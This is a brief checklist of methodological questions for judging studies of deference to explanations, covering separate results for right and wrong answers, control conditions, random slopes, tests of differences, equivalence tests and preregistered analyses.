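- Are there separate results for right and wrong answers? Without them, better judgement and greater deference can look the same.
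- Is there a control for the answer alone, and one for the look of an explanation?
- Does the analysis include random slopes for the effects it tests? More degrees of freedom than participants is a warning sign.
- If the study says that one effect is larger than another, did the researchers test the difference?
- If it says that there is no effect, did the result pass an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance?
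- Which analyses did the researchers plan before seeing the data, and do they report all of them?
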